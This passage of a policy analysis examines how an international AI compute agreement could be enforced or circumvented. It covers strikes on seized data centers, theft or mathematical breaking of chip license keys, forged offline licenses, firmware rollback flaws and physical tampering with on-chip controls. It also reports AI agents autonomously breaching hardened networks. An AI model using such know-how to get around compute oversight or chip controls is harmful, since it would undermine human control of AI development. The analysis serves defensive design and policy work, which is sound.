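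Delaney points out that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and that governments regard hacking as normal but missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects as far outside accepted behavior. A data center that trains AI models may also serve banks and armed forces, so its owner could mistake a strike on it for the start of a wider war.

The reply is that states can escalate to force gradually. They could begin with hacking and small acts of sabotage, which would show how serious they were and leave room for a deal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar escalation that ends with the destruction of data centers or chip factories, and notes that stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. But gradual escalation takes time, so it suits a race that lasts years better than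 a run that lasts two months.

Non-nuclear retaliation can also deter. A state that bombs a seized data center has declared sites of its own, and the other side knows where they are. The Revolutionary Guards described their July attack on Amazon as revenge for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant in Iran. Consolidation would expose both sides to this kind of retaliation. That might make a host less willing to start a breakout, but it could equally make other states less willing to stop one.

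The threat is much more believable against a smaller host without nuclear weapons. The United States and China could together disable a seized site in most countries, and the council's consensus rule would not prevent them from doing so if both wanted to.

### What has already left the building

A strike cannot destroy a model that the host has already copied elsewhere, and even a copy of a partly trained model lets the host resume training. Chips take longer to move. A site with 100,000 H100s holds 12,500 eight-chip servers of about 130 kilograms each, or roughly a hundred truckloads. A host that took the threat of a strike seriously might move some servers out in the first days and accept slower training to keep them. Satellites would probably detect that many trucks leaving but might lose track of where they went.

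The attackers therefore have reason to strike before they are sure what the host is doing. If they wait, the most valuable contents of the building may be gone by the time they hit it.

### Iran's nuclear sites since June 2025

Scher and colleagues name the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear program as a precedent for Protective Actions. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13 but had to cancel because Israel began bombing that day. The United States joined nine days later, and its targets included the underground plant at Fordow. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

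The bombing was a considerable success as destruction, but it did not restore supervision. In November 2026, seventeen months later, inspectors had still not been allowed into any of the bombed sites. The IAEA could not verify what had become of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. Under its own guidelines, it should check such material every month. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained any nuclear material. In the quarter before its November report, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran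 to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany called this "stonewalling." Whether or not Iran was sincere, the standing threat of force meant to deter a state from cheating also gave it an argument for keeping inspectors out. One campaign was also not enough, as the war that began in February 2026 brought new strikes on nuclear facilities, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News).

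Iraq had followed a similar course earlier. UN weapons inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for obstructing inspections, and Iraq did not let them back until November 2002. Scher and colleagues also list this bombing as a precedent.

The comparison with AI has limits. Inspectors were still working in Iran when the strikes began, so the strikes cut off information that the world had been getting. A host that has openly seized a data center has already expelled the inspectors, so a strike would disrupt less monitoring. The Iranian case therefore counts most against bombing a site on suspicion of diversion, while inspectors are still inside and could learn more.

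It also shows how hard it is to tell when a strike has achieved its aim. Under Article XII, a Protective Action ends when the coalition certifies that the prohibited work has stopped, when it verifies that the host has surrendered or destroyed the chips, or when the attacking state decides that the danger is over. Without inspectors, only the attacker's own judgment is left. The problem is worse for AI than for Iran's uranium, because a hidden model can be copied again, while the amount of hidden uranium stays the same.

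### No single target

Dispersed chips are much harder to bomb. If 100,000 of them stood at 10,000 sites, no air force could destroy a useful share, and most of the owners would be businesses and universities that had done nothing wrong. Dispersal protects lawful computing against an enemy like the one Amazon faced, but if the on-chip controls failed, the coalition could not regain control by bombing.

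In practice, most licensed chips would still be in large data centers, which would be as easy to hit as declared ones. The coalition might know less about what was inside them, since licensing alone does not require regular inspections.

Licensing also creates a new target. If an enemy destroyed the licensing office and its backups, chips with short licenses would stop working everywhere within days. Like the Gulf attack, but on a world scale, this would eliminate an enormous amount of computing without freeing any of it from control. The regulator could protect itself by keeping copies of the signing key in several countries, but it would then have to guard each copy against theft.

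## Theft, misuse or breaking of the signing keys

A host country that seizes a data center gets only the chips on its own territory, but someone who copies the right signing key could free chips in any country without going near them. How many chips they could free depends on the key.

### License keys, firmware keys and attestation keys

Anyone with a copy of the regulator's license key can forge licenses that chips will accept as genuine. In Petrie's 2024 design, a forger also needs each chip's ID number. The design gives no figure for the largest allowance a chip should accept, so one forged license might keep a chip running for years.

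The chip maker's firmware key is more powerful in the 2024 design, because a thief could use it to remove the license check altogether. But the thief would have to write firmware that works on a chip whose inner details are secret, and then someone would have to install it on every chip. An attestation report could also expose the altered firmware, as long as the thief cannot alter the part of the chip that produces the report.

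*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that takes this power away from the firmware key. It builds thousands of small security blocks into each chip's circuits. Each block checks licenses independently, and without a valid one it does not perform a simple operation that the chip needs, such as addition. The regulator's public key is part of the circuit, so new firmware cannot change it.

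Each chip has its own attestation key. The key unlocks nothing, but someone who extracts it can make false reports in that chip's name. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how an owner could load the key onto a second chip, which would then answer location checks while the first chip was somewhere else. An owner could also stockpile licenses by falsely reporting that old ones were used up. Each extracted key covers only one chip, so cheating this way on many chips would be slow. Tampering with the manufacturer's list of genuine attestation keys would be quicker, because a cheat who could add entries could register chips that do not exist.

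### Theft, misuse, deletion and mathematical breaks

A thief who copies a key leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The owner also cannot make the key secret again, because another copy may exist even if police arrest the thief.

In misuse, unlike theft, the key never leaves its proper place. An official might sign licenses for a bribe, or a government might order the official to sign them. Petrie's 2024 report gives the example of an employee at a chip maker who creates a modified firmware version. If the signing equipment keeps a record that the employee cannot edit, an auditor can find the extra signatures later. The regulator can then remove the employee, but chips will still accept whatever that person has already signed.

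If an attacker destroyed every copy of the license keys, Petrie writes, the chips would be permanently disabled. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. A state that had few licensed chips and wanted to cripple a rival with many might prefer to delete the keys rather than steal them to free the chips.

In a mathematical break, the attacker calculates the signing key from the public key. This is easy for the toy version of RSA, but breaking the real version would take a far better method or computer. The attacker could read the public key from any chip and would not need to steal the signing key or get help from a corrupt official, so the regulator's guards and vaults would not prevent the attack.

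### Forged licenses used offline

Because chips check licenses offline, the regulator may never see a forged one. If an owner keeps requesting the usual number of genuine licenses but runs the chips on forged ones with larger allowances, the regulator's records look normal.

In the 2024 design, serial numbers offer a small chance of detecting forged licenses, since an attestation of the last license used could reveal a number that the regulator never issued. A careful forger would avoid this by copying the number of a genuine license and changing only the allowance. To detect that forgery, the regulator would need a trustworthy report of how much work the chip had done, or evidence from outside the chip, such as its power use.

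Petrie's 2025 design makes forgery more work. Each block generates a random 128-bit number and accepts only a license signed for that number, and its allowance resets to zero when the power goes off. A thief therefore cannot sell a lifetime's supply of licenses in advance. Customers would have to send the thief new numbers whenever their chips restarted or their allowances ran out, and investigators might notice the traffic. The thief could avoid this by giving customers the key itself, but would then have to trust them to keep it secret.

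### Hardware vaults and shared signing

Petrie recommends keeping license keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant computers that sign messages without releasing the key. An intruder on the regulator's network might still trick the module into signing forged licenses, but could not steal the key. How much this helps depends on the license design. If a module signed 1,000 messages a second, an intruder could get one license for each of a million chips in 17 minutes. Under the 2024 design, those licenses could have large allowances and work long after the regulator had removed the intruder, whereas under the 2025 design they would work only for random numbers that the chips had already sent.

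He also suggests that several independent parties should have to cooperate to sign a license. Suppose any two of three holders can sign, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of losing its secret to a thief. The chance that thieves get exactly two secrets is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.71 percent, and the chance that they get all three is 0.05³, or about 0.01 percent. The total is about 0.7 percent, a seventh of the risk with a single holder.

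Requiring all three signatures would make forgery even less likely, but losing one secret would stop all licensing. The table assumes that each holder also has an independent 5 percent chance of losing its secret through deletion.

| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can forge licenses | Chance that nobody can issue licenses |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single holder | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.01% |
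| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14.3% |

These figures depend on the holders failing independently. If all three use the same model of security module, one flaw in it could expose all of them. Even a 2 percent chance of such a flaw would raise the risk under the two-of-three rule from 0.7 to 2.7 percent. If anything that exposed one holder also exposed the others, the risk would return to 5 percent and the rule would provide no benefit. Holders can make shared failures less likely by using different equipment, staff and software from one another. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar precaution inside the chip, with two security processors from rival blocs and a device that locks if their outputs differ.

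Unnoticed thefts also add up. If each holder has a 5 percent risk of losing its secret each year, the risk over ten years is 40 percent. Someone who collected the secrets over that time would have a 35 percent chance of getting at least two of the three. If the holders made old secrets useless every year, that chance would fall to about 7 percent. Cryptographers know how to do this when the three secrets are shares of one key, because the holders can divide the key again without changing the public key in the chips. If each holder has a separate key, the chips need new public keys as well.

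Shared signing would have to be largely automatic. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips have 1,000 security blocks each, and every block needs two licenses a day, for a total of two billion a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials could not approve that many one by one, so they would have to set rules for their computers to apply. An attacker who corrupted the list of approved chips could then get every holder to sign without stealing anything.

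### Separate keys for batches of chips

Petrie's third defense is to use different license keys for different batches of chips. If a regulator divides a million chips evenly among 50 keys, a thief who steals one key can unlock at most 20,000 chips. Those chips could still complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days if they were all H100s in one data center.

The chips that share a key might well be in one data center if batches follow the order of production, since a large customer could buy a whole batch. If the batches were mixed before sale, a site with 100,000 chips would have only about 2,000 under each key, and those would take almost eight years to complete the same run.

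Batch keys limit the damage only if a thief cannot take them all at once. Fifty keys stored in one module, or protected by one administrator's password, are little safer than a single key. Storing them separately costs more because each location needs its own guards and backups. The regulator could combine batch keys with shared signing, so that a thief would need two secrets to free even one batch of chips.

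### Replacing a stolen key

To recover from a theft, the regulator has to make chips reject the stolen key and accept a new one. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip maker could release firmware containing a new public key and raise the minimum version number so owners could not return to the old firmware. Regulators could then ask for attestations to confirm the change. A stolen firmware key needs a different remedy, because the chip has to stop trusting signatures made with the chip maker's old key. Petrie quotes an Nvidia product brief that lists key revocation among the security features of one version of the H100, but the quoted passage does not explain how revocation works.

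Both remedies require someone to install an update. Honest owners will install it, not least because they will stop receiving licenses signed with the old key. Owners who use forged licenses have a strong reason to refuse. If their chips never connect to a network, nobody can force the update on them, and the old key will work on those chips for as long as they last. Replacing the key therefore secures only the chips of owners who comply. For the rest, the regulator has to find the chips and send someone to the building.

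The 2025 design may not allow even honest owners to change keys. Petrie puts the public key in the circuit itself to prevent anyone from misconfiguring it. He does not discuss replacing it, but a key that nobody can alter presumably cannot be replaced either. This inference fits his warning that deleting all the license keys would disable the chips permanently. He allows for more than one public key in the circuit, so a designer could include spares. The chip would still need memory to record which keys were no longer valid, and an owner who benefited from the old key would try to keep that record from changing.

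Shared signing is more useful here than a replacement key. If the regulator learns that a thief has one of three secrets, the other two holders can keep issuing licenses without an update to the chips, and the thief still needs a second secret to issue any.

### Nvidia, MSI, Microsoft and Bybit

No regulator has a license key for AI chips, so nobody has stolen one. But thieves have stolen other signing keys, including some from Nvidia.

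In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and took two certificates, with their secret keys, that the company had used to sign Windows software. Nvidia discovered the break-in on February 23, and by early March security researchers were finding malicious programs signed with the certificates. Both had expired, in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them so that old hardware would keep working. Microsoft told administrators how to block the certificates, but blocking them everywhere would also have disabled genuine old Nvidia drivers. The group also tried to use what it had stolen to make Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards.

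The closest precedent for the theft of a key whose public half is fixed in a chip is the break-in that the computer maker MSI announced on April 7, 2023. A ransomware group called Money Message published stolen files after MSI did not pay. In early May, the security company Binarly found firmware-signing keys for 57 products among the files, as well as Intel Boot Guard keys for 116 products. Boot Guard checks the first software a computer runs at startup, and a computer maker that uses it permanently burns a fingerprint of its public key into the hardware. MSI could tell customers to install only official updates, but it could not change the fingerprint in machines it had already sold.

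The Microsoft breach was harder to detect. Hackers linked to China obtained a 2016 key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's checks let them use forged tokens to open the email of governments and companies too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, counted 22 affected organizations and more than 500 people. The hackers were reading email by May 15, 2023, and the State Department noticed a month later because it had set up its own alert for unusual access. Microsoft replaced and blocked the key within about three weeks of hearing from the department, but never established how or when the hackers got it. The key should have been retired in 2021, but Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys after one replacement contributed to an outage.

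The State Department could detect the intruders because the forged tokens had to pass through Microsoft's servers, which kept logs. A forged license for an offline chip creates no such logs. Microsoft could also block the old key on its own servers, whereas a chip regulator would need every chip owner to cooperate.

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve large transfers. The FBI blamed North Korea. The thieves compromised a developer at the company that supplied the wallet software and altered the page on which the approvers reviewed transfers. Each approver saw an ordinary transfer but signed a different one, so the thieves did not need to steal any of the approvers' keys. Bybit found out the same day, but the money was already gone. Independent keys did not help because all the approvers relied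 on the same page.

### AI agents that break into networks

Key holders now also have to defend against AI systems that can break into networks by themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, tested two OpenAI models on a simulated company network. Both took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network without deliberately planting a way in, and the models did original security research to get through. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and in April 2026 models had only just beaten a smaller, weakly defended network.

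The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A regulator would have people watching its network and could keep some equipment disconnected. The institute also did not test whether the models could steal a key from a hardware security module.

Still, cheap attacks weaken the case for shared signing. The 0.7 percent figure assumes that breaking into one holder doesn't make it easier to break into the others. If an attacker can run the same capable agent against all three for a few hundred dollars each, a method that works on one may well work on the others. The holders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first, but they have to fix every serious one, while the attacker needs only one in each of two organizations.

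### The lattice results of November 2026

AI systems are also finding weaknesses in cryptography itself. Two sets of findings, made public within three days of each other, affect different signature schemes.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a leading kind of post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The main result is a faster quantum attack on certain structured-lattice problems. Problems of this kind underlie ML-DSA, the main US standard for post-quantum signatures, and ML-KEM, which protects the exchange of encryption keys. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, says they also underlie the signature scheme FN-DSA.

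None of them is broken, because the attack gains its advantage as one dimension of the lattice becomes extremely large, and the standards keep that dimension at 1,024 or less. An expert panel estimated in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still far out of reach. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and other results in its papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. The panel expects others to improve the attack and recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods.

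Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to a similar view. It said the attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer" (reported in Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). On December 3, the US standards agency NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also urged organizations to adopt those standards faster.

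### The unpublished findings of December 2026

The second set of findings concerns cryptography already in wide use. On December 2, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

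Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on December 5 that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They have not published the methods or named the affected schemes, but they said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack needs a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and said it would remain "the domain of national security." The NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems but stressed that it was not optional.

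Outsiders have had to work out the rest from the NSA's advice. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST named no algorithms in its statement and that, as he understands it, the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, examined a list of methods that the NSA wants operators to look for. The list includes elliptic curves other than the large P-384 and P-521, as well as EdDSA, the family that includes the popular Ed25519. It does not include RSA, which uses a different kind of mathematics and much longer keys. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies reported no breakthrough in quantum computing.

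Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already required P-384 or RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. The same choices would probably appear in the new advice even without an attack on smaller curves. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin largely follows Valsorda and takes the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring.

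| Signature scheme | Lattice results (November) | Unpublished findings (December) |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with P-256, Ed25519 | Not affected | Probably weakened, according to Valsorda; Hurst is unsure |
| ECDSA with P-384 | Not affected | No public sign of weakness; the NSA accepts it for now |
| RSA, 3,072 bits or more | Not affected | No public sign of weakness; the NSA accepts it for now |
| ML-DSA | Weaker in theory against quantum computers, not broken | Not affected, according to Anthropic and OpenAI |
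| SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that does not use lattices | Not affected | Not affected, according to Anthropic and OpenAI |

A large enough quantum computer would break the first three rows in any case.

### Chips that cannot change their cryptography

Petrie's main 2025 design uses ECDSA, the elliptic-curve scheme in the first two rows of the table, but does not specify a curve. The design needs a small checking circuit, about 40,000 transistors in each block, which favors short keys. If a chip maker had chosen P-256 and Valsorda is right, anyone able to run the attack could forge licenses for all of those chips. Batch keys or shared signing with separate keys would slow the attacker down, because each key would need its own calculation. Neither would restore security if the calculation became easy to run.

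The high cost of an attack protects AI chip keys less than it protects online banking. Few people would spend millions of dollars to forge one website's identity, but a state might spend that much on a key that controls a million AI chips. Whitehouse's assurance that criminals will not be able to exploit the discovery does not rule out attacks by states, which are the main concern for an AI agreement.

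Petrie recommends putting several kinds of block in each chip, with different signature schemes, some of them resistant to quantum computers. An attacker who broke one scheme would still have to get past the blocks that used the others. But the smallest post-quantum ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA with P-256, so a chip with 1,000 blocks would need about 2.4 megabytes of signatures for each renewal instead of 64 kilobytes. A data center could manage that, but fitting the larger check into thousands of tiny circuits would be harder.

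Some blocks could avoid public-key signatures by sharing a secret 256-bit key with the regulator, so a weakness in elliptic curves would not affect them. But the regulator would have to store a copy of every key. With 1,000 such blocks on each of a million chips, the keys would fill 32 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Most organizations are advised to make their cryptography easy to replace. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group wants operators to be able to swap individual schemes quickly. But adding a new scheme is not enough. Hurst points out that if an attacker can forge certificates under an old key, every device that still trusts that key is exposed, even if it also trusts the replacement. A licensed chip would likewise have to stop accepting the old scheme.

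Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. A chip whose license check is in firmware could follow a similar schedule if its owner cooperated and its startup check used a scheme that was still secure. Hurst advises buyers to ask how to change the algorithm that verifies a device's firmware, and to consider another product if that requires replacing the board. Changing the algorithm in Petrie's security blocks would probably require replacing the AI chip itself.

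## Firmware flaws and physical tampering

An owner who has neither a license nor a stolen signing key can still attack the license check itself. A firmware flaw may let the owner turn the check off with a program. Physical tampering means interfering with the chip, its wiring or its power supply until the check stops working. In both cases the owner has the chip and can take as long as necessary. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip designers usually protect the user against outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker.

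### The cost of unlocking the second chip

A firmware exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in firmware. Developing one may take years of skilled work, but anyone can then copy it to other chips with the same flaw for almost nothing, which makes the attack scalable. Physical tampering is less scalable because the thousandth chip usually costs about as much to tamper with as the tenth.

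If a state sets up 100 laboratory benches that each unlock one chip a week, it frees 5,200 chips a year. If the chips are H100s and join a training run as soon as they are free, the run passes the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations after about six weeks and reaches 5 × 10²⁶, the size of the largest runs of 2025, after two and a half years. A firmware exploit, by contrast, may free every chip of the affected version at once.

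| Method | Chips freed in the first year | Time to complete 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 benches | 5,200 | 2.5 years |
| 1,000 benches | 52,000 | 9 months |
| 10,000 benches | 520,000 | 3 months |
| Firmware exploit at a site with 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 58 days |

These times exclude developing each attack and assume that the benches ruin no chips. The rate of one chip a week is illustrative, not measured. At one chip a day, 100 benches would finish the run in about 11 months, so a lock that can only be opened in a laboratory gives much less protection once the work becomes routine.

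Some physical attacks also scale. If thousands of chips shared a secret, a laboratory that extracted it from one chip could use it on all the others. Designers can prevent this by giving each chip its own secrets.

### Secure boot and rollback protection

Secure boot protects a chip against altered firmware by checking the manufacturer's signature at startup. But firmware with a genuine signature can still have flaws, so chips also need rollback protection, which stops owners from reinstalling old versions with known flaws. Each release has a version number, and the chip stores the lowest number it will accept in a counter that can only increase.

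Suppose version 5 of the firmware has a flaw in its license check and version 6 fixes it. An honest owner installs version 6 and raises the chip's minimum version to 6, after which the chip will never run version 5 again. If an owner refuses the update, the chip's minimum stays at 5 or lower, and the chip can run version 5 for as long as it lasts because the manufacturer's signature on that version is still valid. Even an owner who has only used version 4 can upgrade to version 5 to get the flaw. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) therefore recommends testing every release thoroughly before signing it.

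As with a stolen key, the regulator can withhold licenses from chips that have not updated, but an owner who has already used the flaw to turn off the license check no longer needs licenses.

A flaw in the startup code is worse, because manufacturers often build that code permanently into the hardware. In 2018, security researchers published a flaw of this kind in the Tegra X1, the Nvidia chip in the Nintendo Switch game console. Nintendo could fix the flaw in new consoles but not in the millions it had already sold.

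### Nvidia's cryptocurrency-mining limiter, 2021–22

Nvidia has tried before to restrict what owners do with its chips. In February 2021, it began selling the RTX 3060, a graphics card that ran at half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, to leave more cards for gamers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060*, Nvidia's head of communications said that a "secure handshake" between the driver (the software that operates the card), the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit.

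A month later, in March, Nvidia accidentally removed the mining limiter by releasing a test driver that lacked part of it. The cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. Nvidia withdrew the download, but copies were already circulating, and the driver had no expiry date. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, concluded that miners could use it indefinitely. They needed no laboratory and no skill beyond installing a driver. However, some of the card's other checks still worked, and the driver ran only on Windows, which large mining operations tended to avoid.

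Nvidia put similar limits on most of its other new cards that year. In May 2022, the company NiceHash announced mining software that restored full speed (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022). The software worked on most of the limited cards, according to *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* (Cibean). The limits had therefore lasted about a year against people who stood to gain a few dollars a day per card.

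Petrie expects a licensing check to be easier to build than the mining limiter because a license applies to all work. The limiter had to distinguish mining from everything else a card might be doing, so miners could try to disguise their work. But one bad release with a valid signature could still defeat a licensing scheme, as happened to the limiter in the accident of March 2021. The stakes would also attract much stronger attackers than cryptocurrency miners.

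### Firmware licensing on existing chips

Licensing delivered as a firmware update is the weakest of the proposed defenses and the only one that could be applied to chips already sold. An attacker could use the chip without restriction by preventing it from counting its work, checking the count against its allowance, or halting when the allowance runs out. Petrie suggests comparing several of the chip's clocks, so that an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently. If the readings disagree, the chip would discard the rest of its allowance. He also suggests tying the comparison to an operation the chip performs constantly, so that no workload can avoid it.

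Commercial chips already have similar locks. Intel On Demand lets customers buy licenses that unlock extra features on server processors. Its customers are ordinary companies that would gain little from an expensive attack, so its record does not show how well such a lock would resist an attack by a state.

Existing chips may also lack the memory to run the scheme with short licenses. To stop owners from using a license twice, the chip has to record it somewhere they cannot erase. Petrie proposes eFuses, microscopic fuses that the chip can blow but not restore, and guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds to spare. If each license uses one fuse and the chip has to last five years, each license has to run for about six days with 300 spare fuses, or two months with 30, which is longer than the 58-day training run the scheme is supposed to prevent. Alternatively, the chip could generate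 a random number at each startup and wait for the regulator to sign it, which needs no permanent record but makes the scheme more complicated.

How far an unlicensed chip slows down also matters. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a chip without a license runs at 1 percent of its normal performance. A site with 100,000 H100s would still have the computing power of 1,000 unrestricted ones, enough to pass the draft agreement's limit in 12 days.

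Nvidia designed the H100's security features mainly so that cloud customers could share machines safely. According to the RAND report that Ansari quotes, these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack."

### Thousands of security blocks

Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip to resist attackers who have tools for physical tampering. A block might, for example, read the first digit of a data packet's address and send the packet left or right. If the block's allowance runs out, the packets stop or go to the wrong place, and the chip's results become worthless.

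The blocks take up little space. The circuit that checks signatures needs roughly 9,000 logic gates, at about four transistors each, and the other parts are much smaller. Petrie rounds the total to 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. This favors the defender because the risk of damage accumulates with each block. If an attacker has to alter 1,000 blocks and each alteration has a 99 percent chance of leaving the chip intact, the chance that the chip survives all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. At 99.9 percent, more than a third of the chips survive. The defense therefore depends on keeping each alteration risky, so Petrie would place the security transistors right beside the ones they control.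 The finest details of recent chips are also too small for most of the ion-beam instruments that laboratories use to edit circuits.

The multiplication only helps when the attacker has to defeat each block separately. If all the blocks are copies of one design, they share any logical error in it, and a firmware update cannot correct a circuit. An update also cannot fix a path through the chip that the designers forgot to put behind a block. Petrie's mix of different kinds of block would help with shared design errors. Some blocks would keep a permanent counter instead of generating random numbers. The counter takes about 2,000 one-time memory bits for five years of daily licenses.

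Other blocks would use no cryptography. Each would hold 10,000 secret bits, which the regulator also knows, and every license would have to state 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years of roughly monthly licenses, an observer may know half of the bits. A forger would then have to guess about 25 unknown bits per license, which Petrie calculates would take around a year at one guess a second.

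#### Is there room for side-channel protection?

Ansari doubts that Petrie's budget of 40,000 transistors is enough once a designer includes defenses against physical attacks. Attackers can work out a circuit's secrets from side channels such as its power use and electromagnetic emissions. They can also make a check go wrong by disturbing the circuit's power supply at the right moment. Makers of bank cards and payment terminals have defended against both kinds of attack for decades, and their experience suggests that the defenses need extra circuitry, power and design effort.

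An attacker could use a side channel to steal the secret from blocks that share one with the regulator, but Petrie's main block stores only a public key, so reading it reveals nothing secret. Disturbing the power supply could work against either kind of block, although Petrie expects this to be unreliable against thousands of separate circuits, especially if the blocks make their checks at random times.

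An H100 probably has enough room for better-protected blocks. If protection tripled the size of each block, 10,000 blocks would take up 1.5 percent of the chip instead of 0.5 percent, and a designer could use fewer of them. Nobody will know how large a protected block has to be until someone builds one. Design effort and testing may be harder to find than space.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

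*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes concentrating the protection in one tamper-resistant enclosure, which would hold the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could check the owner's license, enforce limits on training, or sign a statement about what the AI chip had done.

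If sensors detect someone trying to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the key that signs those statements. It could also blow a large number of fuses in the AI chip so that it never works again. The designers keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. They leave the fuses optional because blowing them gives stronger protection, but a false alarm would destroy a chip worth about $30,000.

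The design would also have the guarantee processor stop the AI chip unless the owner installed new firmware regularly, for instance every three months. An owner who refused updates could then exploit a known flaw for three months at most, instead of for the life of the chip. That is still long enough for a 58-day run, so the interval would have to be shorter at large sites. The update requirement would also fail against a flaw that gave the owner full control of the guarantee processor, since the owner could then turn the requirement off.

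Ansari considers an enclosure easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, because designers can concentrate all their defenses on one boundary. But the enclosure creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much the AI chip would slow down if the guarantee processor handled all its traffic. An H100 gives off up to 700 watts of heat, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that cooling requirements may make tamper-resistant enclosures hard to design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but say that early versions may have to compromise on security.

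### Who is attacking, and whether they mind being caught

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers by their means:

- Commercial actors want to avoid licensing costs or reporting rules. They mostly use software, such as altered firmware or flaws in the license check, and well-enforced secure boot can stop much of it.
- Well-funded groups outside government can also attack the hardware, with equipment that anyone can buy. Ansari expects them to do this selectively, not on an industrial scale.
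- States have laboratories that can take a chip apart, map its circuits and edit them.

Ansari thinks even states could not afford to edit thousands of chips one at a time. A bigger danger is that a state could insert a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, because every chip from that production line would then have it. Petrie would look for such tampering by auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips. A country that makes its own AI chips could do most of this tampering before any inspector saw them.

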